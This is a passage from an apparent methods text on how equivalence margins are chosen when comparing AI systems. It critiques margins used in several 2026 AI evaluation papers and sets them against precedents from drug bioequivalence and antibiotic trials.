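Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, combined two of these justifications. They tested whether the usual way of scoring translated documents reflects how well the sentences fit together. Ten professional translators scored English-to-Korean translations from 0 to 100. Some documents came from a single system, while others mixed passages from several systems, so terminology and level of politeness could change from one sentence to the next.

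Kim and colleagues set a margin of 3 points because this was about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and smaller than the typical disagreement between raters. The coherent documents scored 1.00 points lower than the mixed ones, with a 90% interval from −2.05 to 0.04. The two sets of documents therefore count as equivalent at the 3-point margin, and would at any margin above 2.05 points.

The justification is weaker than the result. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 14 points, but each condition had 5,920 scores. If the scores were independent, the standard error of an average would be about 0.2 points. Kim and colleagues say that annotator noise "is averaged out" in samples of this size. Disagreement between two raters on one passage is therefore weak evidence of whether a 3-point gap between two averages matters.

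The gaps between translation systems are a better guide. When the nine machine systems translated whole documents, 12 of the 36 possible pairs had average scores less than 3 points apart. One of these pairs was the two highest-scoring machine systems, which Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis placed in different groups. Their margin was for comparing types of document, and a team that used it to choose a translation system could treat the top two as the same.

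The problem is worse for some of the automatic metrics in the study. For CometKiwi-XXL, which scores translations from 0 to 1, the margin was 0.05. The nine systems' averages ranged only from 0.806 to 0.861, so all but one of the 36 pairs of systems differed by less than the margin. The comparison between coherent and mixed documents would have passed with a much smaller margin, since its 90% interval ran from −0.006 to 0.007.

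### Doubling an observed tolerance

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, based a margin on variation inside language models. The study used probes, small programs trained to predict a model's mistakes from its internal activity. Each probe's score is its correlation with the model's errors, after controlling for the model's confidence. Carmichael compared linear probes with small neural networks on ten models and found their scores equivalent within 0.03.

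That margin, 0.03, is twice 0.015, an upper limit on how much the score changed between the three best layers of any model tested. For the six models whose ranges Carmichael lists, the score changed by at most 0.009, less than a third of the margin. Even if switching layers makes little difference to the score, a difference twice as large may not be negligible. Differences between probe types also behave differently from differences between layers, because a better type of probe could raise the score in every model.

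After Carmichael tuned the neural probes' settings, the tuned probes beat the linear ones in all 11 comparisons, by 0.014 to 0.067, and by more than 0.03 in eight of them. The finding of equivalence therefore applies only to the untuned probes.

A margin is better based on the study's own conclusions. Carmichael counts the signal as lost when the score is 0.15 or less and as healthy in the main test suite when it is at least 0.21. A different probe would overturn the finding that some models have lost the signal only if it raised their scores across that gap of 0.06. None of the tuned probes did, and their highest score in a model that had lost the signal was 0.172.

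### Random variation and systematic loss

The main objection to all these margins is that random variation averages out over many uses, but a systematic loss does not. Suppose accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a new training method is 1 point worse on average. If a company trains one model with each method, the new method has a 24% chance of producing the better model, so the company may not notice the loss. Over many retrainings, however, the new method causes an average of 100,000 extra errors in every 10 million answers.

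The same thing happens with the essays. If marks average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and the pass mark is 50, about 16% of pupils fail. A model that marks every essay 3 points lower raises this to 24%, although 3 points is less than the typical gap between two teachers. This happens because the model lowers every pupil's mark, whereas disagreements between teachers raise some marks and lower others.

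Results on PolitiFact from He and colleagues show that an agreement score can fail to reflect a systematic difference. GPT-4o mini tended to rate statements near the middle of the scale instead of calling them true or false. This hardly changed the average α when the model replaced one worker in 43, but if the model labeled the whole dataset, it could give far fewer clear verdicts than people would.

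Margins based on noise also get wider as measurement gets worse. On the RTE benchmark, the standard deviation between runs is 6.1 points, so with a margin of one standard deviation, a method that is 6 points worse would count as equivalent because training is unstable. A research team could likewise widen its margin by hiring less careful annotators. Calderon and colleagues recommend the opposite, with the narrowest margin for models that replace crowd workers.

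### When people disagree about the answer

Defenders of these margins can reply that a difference smaller than human disagreement may have no agreed meaning. If one viewer gives a film 3 stars and another gives it 4, neither is wrong. Many labeling tasks have no single correct answer, as He and colleagues note, which is why they compare the model with individual people. A researcher who would accept any viewer's rating has little reason to reject a model's rating that is as typical as a viewer's.

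This reply works when the disagreement is a matter of taste, each judgment stands alone, and the model's deviations do not all go in the same direction. It is much weaker for averages. Individual viewers may differ by a full star, but a film's average over thousands of ratings is stable. A model that rated every horror film half a star lower than viewers do would change the rankings, even though each of its ratings looked like one a person might give.

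The reply also fails when people disagree because they don't know the answer. The PolitiFact workers had an α of only 0.098, but fact-checkers had already given each statement a verdict. A researcher can compare the model with those verdicts and set the margin in points of accuracy, based on the harm wrong labels would do.

Sometimes people disagree only because of how the researcher asks the question. In Kim and colleagues' study, agreement on the scores was low, with an α below 0.25 in every condition. But when three readers compared coherent and mixed versions of the same passage, they picked the coherent one as the work of a single translator in 87.3% of 102 trials, with an α of 0.73. The scores were equivalent within 3 points, yet readers usually saw the difference when asked about it directly. Kim and colleagues conclude that the failure to detect coherence comes from the scoring method,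 not the people using it.

Variation between training runs supports a margin only if the company could reduce the variation and chooses not to. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 point and each run costs $10,000. Training five models and keeping the best would raise expected accuracy by about 1.2 points and cost an extra $40,000. If the company knows this and still trains only one, a point of accuracy is apparently worth less than about $34,000 to it. By that standard, it should accept a new method that loses a point if the method saves at least $34,000 per training run. If the company has never considered the extra runs, its tolerance of the variation is not evidence of what a point is worth to it.

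## Margins taken from convention, and where ten percent comes from

A team that cannot estimate how much harm an error does, or measure how much variation is already accepted, can still adopt a margin that others have used. The best-known margins come from drug regulation. Regulators chose each one for a particular measurement and reason, so it is worth adopting only if both fit the new comparison.

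### Twenty percent for generic drugs

In the early 1970s, doctors reported poisonings with digoxin, a heart drug. *Bioequivalence*, a short history of the subject, describes how a British company changed its manufacturing process and unintentionally increased the amount of digoxin its tablets delivered to the blood. Two tablets with the same dose of a drug could evidently have different effects.

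In studies of generic drugs, healthy volunteers usually take both the generic and the original in random order, and researchers measure the total amount of drug that reaches the blood and its peak concentration. Under the older rule, the generic's average could be between 80% and 120% of the original's. In 1992, FDA recommended comparing the averages as a ratio on a log scale, where 80% and 125% are equally far from 100%. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio must lie between 80% and 125%.

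FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001) explains in a footnote that the limits are generally "based on a clinical judgment" that regulators should keep products outside them off the market. The footnote cites no study. FDA repeated it in a 2022 draft and finalized the new guidance in May 2026.

The rule is stricter than "within 20 percent" suggests, because the whole confidence interval has to fall within the limits. Suppose 24 volunteers take both products and a person's blood level typically varies by 20% from one dose to the next. The generic then passes only if its observed average is between about 88% and 113% of the original's. The 20% applies to blood levels, not to the amount of drug in the tablet, where FDA generally accepts a difference of no more than 1% in labeled strength.

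Individual patients can still have larger changes. *Generic-reference and generic-generic bioequivalence of forty-two, randomly-selected, on-market generic products* compared generics of 14 drugs with the originals in individual volunteers. The total amount absorbed differed by more than 25% in 16% of the comparisons, and the peak concentration did in 32%. Some of this is variation between doses, which would appear even if a volunteer took the same product twice.

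The clinical judgment behind the 20% depends on the two products having the same active ingredient. If the same molecule reaches the blood in similar amounts, little else could make its effects differ. Two AI models have no such common ingredient, and they can fail on quite different questions even when their average scores are similar. A 20% loss would also take a model from 80% accuracy to 64%, which few users would call equivalent. Even for response time and cost, where a ratio makes sense, the limits of 80 and 125 percent need a new justification.

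### Ten percent for drugs with little room for error

For some drugs, a small change in blood level can make the treatment fail or poison the patient. Regulators call these narrow therapeutic index drugs, and the blood thinner warfarin is a standard example. European regulators normally narrow the range for them to 90 to 111 percent, which is a ten percent margin on the log scale.

The FDA adjusts the limits for each drug according to how much blood levels vary when the same person takes the original product more than once. If that variation is about 10 percent, the limits are 90 to 111 percent. They widen as the variation increases, but never beyond 80 to 125 percent.

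This margin is based on measured variation, with a cap that stops noisy measurements from widening it indefinitely. FDA reserves narrow limits for drugs where a small change is dangerous. In its 2001 guidance, it warned that scaling alone could narrow the limits unnecessarily for a drug that varies little but is safe over a wide range of doses.

In this part of drug regulation, ten percent is the strict margin, used where the usual one could hurt someone. An AI team that cites it as an ordinary tolerance misreads the precedent. The practice of tightening a standard margin when errors are more serious does apply to AI.

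### Ten points for antibiotics

Antibiotic trials are a closer parallel to tests of model accuracy because they compare the percentages of patients cured. In 1992, the FDA advised antibiotic makers to base the margin on the cure rate of the better drug in the trial: 10 percentage points if it cured at least 90% of patients, 15 points if it cured 80 to 89%, and 20 points if it cured 70 to 79%.

The scale kept trials small. Estimates of cure rates near 50% are noisier than estimates near 100%, so a trial with a fixed margin needs more patients when fewer recover. The table assumes both drugs have the same cure rate and the trial has 80% power to keep the lower end of a 95% confidence interval above the margin.

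| Cure rate | Sliding margin | Patients per group | Patients per group with a fixed 10-point margin | Failures can rise under the sliding scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10 points | 142 | 142 | from 10% to 20% |
| 80% | 15 points | 112 | 252 | from 20% to 35% |
| 70% | 20 points | 83 | 330 | from 30% to 50% |

The trials with the lowest cure rates needed the fewest patients. The margin also depended on the observed cure rates. If two drugs each cured 90% of patients in the long run, the better observed rate could by chance be 89%, giving a margin of 15 points, or 91%, giving a margin of 10.

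The more serious problem was that many people with mild infections, such as sinusitis, recover without treatment. A drug with a cure rate 15 or 20 percentage points below an antibiotic's could therefore be no better than a placebo. The FDA dropped the scale in 2001 and began asking for margins based on how much the existing drug adds over no treatment, the preserved-gain approach. It now accepts a ten-point margin for several serious infections, including those of the skin and urinary tract, where older trials suggest that antibiotics raise the cure rate by well over ten points compared with no treatment.

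Other antibiotic trials use other margins. CAP-IT, which tested lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia, set a margin of 8 percentage points for the increase in the share of children needing more antibiotics. That share was 0.1 points higher with the reduced treatment, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9.

The antibiotic reasoning can justify a ten-point margin for a model only if the current model beats a sensible baseline by much more than ten points. Keeping trials small is a weaker reason for such a margin in AI, because recruiting another seriously ill patient can cost thousands of dollars, while another benchmark question usually costs very little.

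### One point for classifiers

Machine learning has its own convention. In *Time for a change*, Benavoli and colleagues (2017) proposed treating two classifiers as practically equivalent if their average accuracies differ by less than one percentage point. They call this range a region of practical equivalence.

Their method is Bayesian, so it assigns a probability to every possible size of the true difference. They declare two classifiers equivalent on a dataset if the probability that the difference is within one point exceeds 95%. With their default settings, this is slightly stricter than TOST at the same margin, because the remaining 5% has to cover both directions together. They compared five classifiers in pairs on 54 datasets. Of the 540 comparisons, 80 showed equivalence, including 6 in which an ordinary test found a significant difference.

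*Time for a change* says only that 1% "seems to be a reasonable choice" for classification and that other fields might need another value. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) justifies the margin more fully, arguing that a classifier's small lead in an experiment can disappear in use because the data change over time or the training examples were unrepresentative. It calls one percentage point a sensible default and suggests that researchers who are unsure show results for several margins. *Making the Dynamic Time Warping Distance Warping-Invariant* (2019), a study of methods for comparing time series, used the same kind of test with a margin of half a percentage point.

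Changing data are at least as big a problem for today's AI systems, so this reason partly applies to them too. It is a good argument against paying extra for a model with a one-point lead. But it doesn't show that a one-point loss is harmless, since the loss may persist or grow on new data. It also doesn't justify any particular margin, because a change in the data could outweigh a lead of half a point or of three points.

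### Medical margins for a speech detector

In *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026) justified their equivalence margin for an AI system by comparing it with margins used in medicine. They tested Resemble AI's detector of AI-generated speech, and most of them work for the company. The detector is meant for phone calls, and European privacy law is a reason to show that its decisions do not depend on what people say or who they are.

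The detector correctly classified 98.3% of 10,240 recordings, half of them real speech and half cloned voices. The study then compared its accuracy on harmless and fraudulent messages, men and women, younger and older speakers, and speakers from the eastern and western United States. In all seven comparisons, the whole 99% interval for the difference lay within the required ±2 percentage points.

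The 99% interval is a demanding choice, since it runs each one-sided test at 0.5% instead of 5%. To put the 2 points in context, Müller and colleagues cite three trials with wider margins:

- AMPLIFY, a trial of a treatment for blood clots, used 3.5 points.
- CAP-IT used 8 points.
- SECOND-LINE, a trial of HIV drugs, used 12 points.

Although 2 is less than 12, it may still be too large for this purpose. CAP-IT's investigators could accept some extra re-treatment because children would take less of an antibiotic. But when a detector works less well for people from one region, no benefit offsets the loss.

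The scales are also hard to compare. At 98.3% accuracy, a 2-point loss more than doubles the errors, from 1.7% to 3.7% of answers. The detector was right on 98.7% of recordings from eastern speakers and 97.7% of those from western speakers, with a 99% interval for the gap from 0.3 to 1.7 points. It passed the equivalence test, although its error rate was about three quarters higher for western speakers. If the whole gap came from real recordings, the gap on those would be about 2 points, and the extra errors would be real callers mistaken for fakes.

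Müller and colleagues also argue that 2 points is a demanding margin because random halves of the real recordings sometimes failed the same test. Those halves had only 1,280 recordings each. With ten times as many recordings, the halves would nearly always pass, though a 2-point difference would matter just as much to a caller. The intervals may also be too narrow, because they were calculated as if every recording were independent, when the same speakers and sentences recur.

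### Ten points without a recorded reason

A clear recent example of a ten-percent margin in AI is *The Organization of Inference* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026), which tested whether AI agents that repair software do better if they write a plan first. The agents attempted each of 40 tasks three times with each of two models, for a total of 240 attempts per method. Each attempt had a budget of 12,000 tokens (fragments of text).

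Agents that started work directly succeeded in 133 attempts, or 55.4%. Those that planned first succeeded in 109, with one result missing. Zhang and colleagues had set an equivalence margin of ±10 percentage points in the probability of success, and they ran TOST twice to allow for the missing result.

| Missing result counted as | Success with planning | Difference from direct work | TOST p-value |
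| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | 45.4% | −10.00 points | .500 |
| Success | 45.8% | −9.58 points | .471 |

The first p-value is one half because the estimate sits exactly on the margin. The test against a loss of ten points or more uses

t₋ = (d + ε) / SE = (−10 + 10) / SE = 0

A t distribution is symmetric around zero, so half of it lies above zero and the p-value is 0.5. The other test, against a gain of ten points or more, rejects easily, but the TOST p-value is the larger of the two. The standard error doesn't affect this result, so a study with 4,000 tasks and the same estimate would also have a p-value of 0.5, although its interval would be much narrower.

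In the second row, the estimate is 0.42 points inside the margin. The p-value of .471 corresponds to a t₋ of about 0.07, which implies a standard error of about 5.7 points. With 40 tasks, the 90% interval extends 9.6 points on each side of the estimate. To pass, the observed difference would have had to be within about 0.4 points of zero.

Even if the two methods were equally good, the test therefore had only about a 5% chance of declaring them equivalent, or nearly 20% using the slightly smaller standard error implied by the paper's bootstrap interval. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 90 to 110 tasks. Failure was likely even for equally good methods, so it adds little to what the interval already shows. Zhang and colleagues interpret the result cautiously, saying that planning could still carry a substantial penalty and that the data do not support a meaningful advantage.

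They also disclose where the margin came from. It is in their internal protocol, but the archived materials give no rationale for it based on deployment costs or power. Setting the margin in advance prevented them from adjusting it to the results, but did not establish that a ten-point difference was small enough to ignore. A power calculation would have shown that 40 tasks were too few to test for equivalence within that margin.

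There might be a reason for choosing ten points. With a budget of 24,000 tokens, agents that planned first succeeded 29.6 percentage points more often than those that did not, and ten points is small by comparison. But for someone running the agents on 10,000 tasks with the smaller budget, a ten-point loss means 1,000 more failed repairs.

### Comparing a small gap with a large one

Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, did justify their margin by comparing it with a larger difference. They asked 47 people to rate, on a scale of 1 to 5, how closely ten models' answers to 62 questions matched an expert's. They converted the ratings to a deviation score from 0% (a perfect match) to 100% (the worst possible). Two models averaged 47.0% and 49.4%, while the other eight averaged between 77.6% and 80.5%.

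They set a margin of 5 points to test whether those eight models were equivalent. They reasoned that a 5-point difference would be negligible when choosing a model, because the gap between the two groups of models was 30 to 48 points across subjects. (The gap in professional knowledge was 19.2 points.) All 28 pairs among the eight passed at 5 points, and 24 passed at 3 points. They also planned a check at 7 points.

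A difference of 5 points equals 0.2 points on the original rating scale, which sounds small. But the gap to the two best models is a weak reason to call that difference negligible. If the study had left those two models out, the reason would disappear, although the other eight would be just as similar. Someone who can use only those eight, perhaps because of price or privacy rules, is not helped by knowing that another model is 30 points better. Aledhari and colleagues call the margin pre-specified, but the gap they cite to justify it comes from the same data.

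The reported passes are also inconsistent with the test described, an unpaired t test on the 62 question scores. The published intervals for Llama (77.6%) and Qwen (80.5%) imply a standard error of about 2.25 points for the difference. At a 5-point margin, the test statistic is then (5 − 2.9)/2.25, or 0.93, which is below the roughly 1.66 needed to pass. At 3 points, those intervals are too wide for any of the 28 pairs to pass. A paired test would have a much smaller standard error, because the eight models tended to do badly on the same questions, and all 28 pairs would probably pass at 5 points. The claim of equivalence at that margin may well be right, but the described analysis does not support it.

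### Margins in AI papers from 2026

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared a small model that adjusts sound settings with GPT-4o mini, using listeners' ratings from 1 to 5. Its margin was 0.25 rating points, which the paper defends as stricter than half a standard deviation (0.44 points). As with the speech detector, the main argument is that the margin is stricter than a loose convention. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the models passed as equivalent even though the data suggest a small real difference.

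*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when extended reasoning fails, used a margin of 5 points because that was the smallest change it would attribute to a model's preferences. Matching the margin to this threshold is a strength, because TOST counts a difference of exactly 5 points as too large, so a pass is evidence against any effect that reaches the threshold. The paper instead lists the match as a limitation, on the grounds that an effect at the threshold might remain. The test's weakness is that it used three runs per condition. Comparing the 5,000 individual answers would have been stronger, but the researchers had not linked the answers across conditions.

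*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ways of routing text to different parts of a language model and tested three margins for the loss, a measure of prediction error. The table compares these papers with others from the same year.

| Study | Measure | Margin | Stated reason | Other margins tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and colleagues | Accuracy of speech detection | 2 points, with a 99% interval | Narrower than three medical trials; close to sampling noise | None |
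| Kim and colleagues | Translation ratings, 0 to 100 | 3 points | About 0.2 standard deviations; below typical rater disagreement | 5 and 7 |
| Aledhari and colleagues | Deviation from expert answers, 0 to 100% | 5 points | Small next to the gap between two groups of models | 3 and 7 |
| *The Deterministic Horizon* | Accuracy | 5 points | Same as the paper's threshold for an effect | None with the test |
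| Zhang and colleagues | Share of software tasks solved | 10 points | None in the archived materials | None |
| *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* | Sound ratings, 1 to 5 | 0.25 | Stricter than half a standard deviation | None with the test |
| Carmichael | Correlation between probe scores and model errors | 0.03 | Twice an observed tolerance | None with the test |
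| *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* | Language-model loss | 0.03 | Equal to about one unit of perplexity, another measure of prediction error | 0.02 and 0.05 |

These papers are not a representative sample, but none of the reasons they give concerns the consequences of an error. Most are comparisons of the margin with another number, such as a standard deviation, a larger gap or another field's margin. The reason given for the loss margin is only a conversion to a different unit.

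A sensitivity check is informative only if it could change the conclusion. Kim and colleagues point out that passing at 3 points implies passing at any wider margin, so their checks at 5 and 7 could not have overturned the result. Aledhari and colleagues ran a check at 3 points that could have changed their conclusion, and for four pairs their data could not show a difference within that margin.

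### What a shared margin can offer

The main argument for a convention is that it prevents people who want to pass the test from choosing their own margin. A generic drug company whose product absorbs poorly cannot widen the limits to 75–133 percent to accommodate it. A convention also makes results comparable. If every developer of compressed models tested on the same benchmark with a 2-point margin, a reader could see which methods pass without working out what each developer meant by "equivalent". Finally, a convention gives researchers a starting point when their readers have many different uses in mind.

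These advantages depend on having one number for each kind of measurement. The five margins in the table for scores out of 100 range from 2 to 10 points, and the medical trials cited for the speech detector used margins of 3.5, 8 and 12. A team that looks across fields can find a respectable precedent for almost any round number, so it can still choose its margin freely, which a convention is supposed to prevent.

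A shared margin can also repeat the same mistake in every study that uses it. The FDA's sliding scale was public, fixed and the same for every company, but for nine years it allowed margins that could exceed the whole benefit of treatment for some infections. Making studies comparable did not correct this, so regulators had to return to the purpose of a margin and ask what patients would lose.

Benchmark maintainers are well placed to set a convention for AI, because they know what their questions measure and how much scores vary. They could publish a default margin, explain why they chose it, and state which uses need a narrower one. The FDA's limits for narrow therapeutic index drugs work similarly, with 80 to 125 percent as the widest range and tighter limits where a small change is dangerous.

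A company whose break-even point is below the benchmark's default margin should use its break-even point as the margin instead. If its break-even point is higher, it may have good reason to switch to a model that fails the equivalence test at the default margin, but it should not call the models equivalent by the benchmark's standard.

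## Comparisons in which the margin decides the verdict

The same results can show that two systems are equivalent at one margin and fail to show it at a slightly smaller one. Knopov and Shvai compared eight pairs of training methods at margins of 1 and 2 percentage points of accuracy, and for three pairs the verdict depended on the margin.

Six of the comparisons used BERT models. Three compared two learning rates for fine-tuning (the learning rate controls how much a model changes at each training step), and three tested whether one million steps of initial training were as good as two million. The benchmarks were RTE, SST-2 and MNLI, which has the same kind of questions as RTE but many more of them. The other two comparisons used small image classifiers. One compared two training algorithms (Adam and SGD), and the other compared two activation functions (GELU and tanh). Knopov and Shvai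 matched the runs by seed and analyzed the difference within each pair.

| Comparison (first minus second) | Pairs of runs | Gap in points | 90% interval | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | Passes above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images: Adam, SGD | 10 | −0.02 | −0.80 to 0.77 | Equivalent | Equivalent | 0.80 |
| Images: GELU, tanh | 10 | 0.12 | −0.56 to 0.81 | Equivalent | Equivalent | 0.81 |
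| MNLI: lower, higher learning rate | 25 | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.52 | Equivalent | Equivalent | 0.52 |
| SST-2: lower, higher learning rate | 25 | 0.84 | 0.67 to 1.01 | Not shown | Equivalent | 1.01 |
| RTE: lower, higher learning rate | 25 | 9.83 | 7.37 to 12.29 | Not shown | Not shown | 12.29 |
| MNLI: one, two million steps | 5 | −0.94 | −1.14 to −0.73 | Not shown | Equivalent | 1.14 |
| SST-2: one, two million steps | 5 | −1.01 | −1.37 to −0.65 | Not shown | Equivalent | 1.37 |
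| RTE: one, two million steps | 5 | 4.04 | −1.34 to 9.43 | Not shown | Not shown | 9.43 |

The last column gives the distance from zero to the farther end of the interval, which is the margin at which the verdict changes. For the learning rates on SST-2, the interval extends past the 1-point margin by only 0.01 points (p = 0.059). SST-2 has 872 sentences, so the verdict depends on a difference of less than a tenth of a sentence per run.

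Knopov and Shvai took both margins from their comparison of energy-based models, where they had reasoned that a gain below 0.01 AUROC would not justify a more complex method. That reason does not apply to a learning rate, because changing it takes no extra compute. The lower rate is the better choice for fine-tuning BERT on SST-2, even though the two rates are equivalent within 2 points. The second million training steps, however, double the compute for initial training and add only about one point, so a team could reasonably decide to skip them.

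### Separating the gap from the uncertainty

Neither RTE comparison shows equivalence at either margin. In one, the lower learning rate is clearly better, since the whole interval for the difference lies above 7 points. In the other, which compares training steps, the interval is almost 11 points wide, and five pairs of runs are too few to show even which option is better.

The smallest margin that passes is the sum of two parts:

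smallest passing margin = |observed gap| + half the width of the 90% interval

Two systems pass an equivalence test when the observed gap between them plus its uncertainty is less than the margin. More data shrinks the uncertainty, but the gap approaches the true difference, which may not be small. For Adam and SGD, the gap is 0.02 points and the uncertainty is 0.78, so the comparison would fail at a half-point margin for lack of runs. About 63 pairs of runs would give an 80% chance of passing if the two algorithms are equally good. For the learning rates on SST-2, the gap is 0.84 points and the uncertainty is 0.17, so more runs would probably not bring the total below half a point.

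*Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* (Isager and Fitzgerald, 2024) recommends a procedure that reports the two kinds of failure separately. It adds two tests to TOST, one for a difference below −ε and one for a difference above +ε. The procedure has four possible conclusions: worse by more than the margin, equivalent, better by more than the margin, or inconclusive. Equivalence still requires the 90% interval to lie inside the margins. Concluding "worse" or "better" requires the whole 95% interval to lie beyond the corresponding margin, because a true difference inside the margins could produce a false alarm in either direction. The extra tests do not reduce the power of the equivalence test.

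With this procedure, the lower learning rate is better on RTE by more than the margin, whether the margin is 1 point or 2. The comparison of training steps on RTE is inconclusive at both margins.

The procedure also shows when people disagree only about how large a gap has to be to matter. On SST-2, the 95% interval for the gap between learning rates runs from about 0.6 to 1.0 points. Someone with a half-point margin would conclude that the lower rate is better by an amount that matters, while someone with a 2-point margin would conclude that the rates are equivalent. More runs would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree about the size of the gap.

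With a margin of 1 point, the result is inconclusive, so more runs could help in principle. Knopov and Shvai's power formula gives 116 runs per method if the true gap is 0.84 points. That is a lot of training to find out whether the gap is below 1 point, and few decisions would depend on the answer.

### Precise measurements of a small gap

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* compared five routing methods by their loss on 50 batches of held-out text. All 10 pairs of methods passed the equivalence test at a margin of 0.03, but only 5 passed at 0.02.

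The five pairs failed mainly because of their observed gaps, which were between 0.016 and 0.023, and only slightly because of uncertainty. Every 95% interval excluded zero. The largest gap was between a method that routes text once, to 12 experts, and one that routes it three times, to 4 experts each time. Its 90% interval ran from 0.017 to 0.030, so the pair would need a margin of about 0.030 to pass, and the gap makes up more than three quarters of that.

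The main question is therefore whether a gap of 0.02 matters, and in the paper's own comparisons the negligible and meaningful gaps are close in size. A sixth method, a standard linear router, had a loss 0.033 lower than the best of the five. The paper presents this as evidence that the test can detect a real difference, so it treats 0.023 as negligible but not 0.033. But the 90% interval for the linear router's advantage ran from 0.025 to 0.041. At a margin of 0.03 that result is inconclusive, and at 0.05 the linear router would also pass as equivalent. The paper reports a sensitivity check at 0.05 for the original five methods only. The five methods pass as equivalent and the linear router does not only when the margin is between about 0.03 and 0.041.

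Even the claim that all 10 pairs pass at 0.03 is borderline. The interval for the widest pair ends at 0.030, to three decimal places. The paper counts this as a pass, although its null hypothesis includes a difference of exactly 0.03. Neighboring batches of text can be similar, so the researchers also resampled the batches in blocks of five. The interval then ended at 0.031, outside the margin, but the paper still lists the pair as equivalent.

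These intervals cover variation between batches of text but not between training runs. The researchers trained each method with three seeds and published the perplexities, which convert directly to losses. Averaged over the three runs, the widest gap falls from 0.023 to about 0.013, with a 90% interval from just above zero to about 0.025. The pair now passes comfortably at 0.03 but still fails at 0.02. About half of the 0.025 margin it needs comes from the uncertainty of having only three runs per method. On a second collection of text, also with three runs each, the two methods had almost the same perplexity (34.25 and 34.22).

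A small gap in loss is also a poor guide to gaps in other measures. The researchers tested three of the routing methods on three benchmarks of common sense and grade-school science, with a margin of 2 accuracy points. Only one of the nine comparisons passed, and the method with the lowest loss was the least accurate on two of the benchmarks. The models were so small that they scored close to chance, so these results are weak evidence about larger models. Still, the results give a team that cares about accuracy a reason to set its margin on accuracy.

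### Too few programming tasks

In *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, Patodiya (2026) tested 24 compressed and uncompressed versions of the code-writing model Qwen2.5-Coder on a laptop. Each version attempted the same 542 Python tasks. The equivalence margin was 3 percentage points, or about 16 tasks. Patodiya discloses choosing this margin after seeing the results, and reports that the main verdicts stay the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points.

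That is a narrow range. The table shows how the verdicts would change at margins of 2 and 4 points. The first four rows compare a version labeled 4-bit with the most precise version tested at the same size, and the last compares two compressed models of different sizes. The labels understate the precision, since the 4-bit versions store an average of 4.9 to 6.4 bits per weight and the 2-bit version stores about 3.2. Sizes are in billions of parameters, and a positive gap favors the first version named.

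| Comparison | Gap in points | 90% interval | 2-point margin | 3-point margin | 4-point margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B: 4-bit, 16-bit | −3.3 | −5.7 to −0.9 | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| 1.5B: 4-bit, 16-bit | 0.2 | −2.2 to 2.6 | Not shown | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| 3B: 4-bit, 16-bit | 1.3 | −0.6 to 3.1 | Non-inferior | Non-inferior | Equivalent |
| 7B: 4-bit, 8-bit | −0.7 | −2.6 to 1.1 | Not shown | Equivalent | Equivalent |
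| 3B 4-bit, 7B 2-bit | 0.55 | −2.40 to 3.51 | Not shown | Non-inferior | Equivalent |

In the last four rows, the gaps are at most 1.3 points and the uncertainty is between about 1.9 and 3.0 points. These comparisons fail to show equivalence within 2 points mainly because they have too few tasks. If the true differences are zero, they would need roughly 1,500 to 3,700 tasks for an 80% chance of showing it. Reading "not shown" as a sign that compression did damage would be a mistake, the reverse of the usual one of treating a non-significant difference as proof that two systems perform the same.

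The smallest model, by contrast, likely lost some performance when compressed. Its solve rate fell by 3.3 points, and the whole 90% interval for the difference is below zero. However, the difference is not statistically significant after Patodiya's correction for testing four sizes (p = 0.14). This comparison would pass an equivalence test only with a margin above 5.7 points.

When the evidence is this close to the boundary, the choice of statistical method can also change the verdict. Patodiya tested non-inferiority at all four model sizes together, correcting for multiple tests. For the 1.5B and 7B models, one method gave p = 0.041 and another p = 0.051, on either side of 0.05.

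A developer may not need to decide on a margin to choose a file. In the last comparison, the 3B version solved 366 tasks and the 7B version solved 363, while the 7B version used about twice as much energy per solved task. The 3B version is the better choice on both counts. That it failed at the 2-point margin means only that the results on these 542 tasks do not rule out a loss somewhat larger than 2 points on other tasks of the same kind.

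### A five-point margin and three runs

*The Deterministic Horizon* tested whether models solve long puzzles more accurately when a prompt encourages them to reason at greater length. The paper reports equivalence tests for four models, whose accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.0 points. All four passed at a margin of 5 points.

The paper does not give the intervals, but the gains and their p-values imply that the upper ends of the 90% intervals are between about 2.8 and 3.5 points. All four results would therefore fail an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points. That margin matters because the researchers predicted a gain of less than 2 points from longer reasoning if, as their theory holds, the errors come from limits in how models keep track of information. They expected a gain of more than 10 points if the errors came from a bias toward short answers. The results easily rule out a 10-point gain,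 but they do not show that the gain is below 2 points.

The test would again fail at 2 points because of imprecision. With three paired runs, the cutoff from the t distribution is 2.92, so the interval is wide even though the observed gains are small. The runs also differ less than new experiments would. The researchers used the same puzzles in each run and set the temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words. The remaining variation came from small inconsistencies in the hardware and servers. Repeating the runs therefore shows how stable the scores are on those puzzles, but gives little information about how the effect would vary on new ones. The researchers call the equivalence result only suggestive.

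Gains smaller than the 5-point threshold may also matter. The threshold came from a different part of the study, in which the researchers told the models how many steps each puzzle required. This raised accuracy by an average of 5.7 points, with a range of 3.6 to 6.9. The researchers rounded the average down to 5 and used it as the smallest gain from fine-tuning that would support the preference explanation. With enough data, a 3.6-point gain from longer reasoning would pass as equivalent to no gain, even though it would match the smallest benefit any model got from knowing the number of steps.

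### A better model that passes as equivalent

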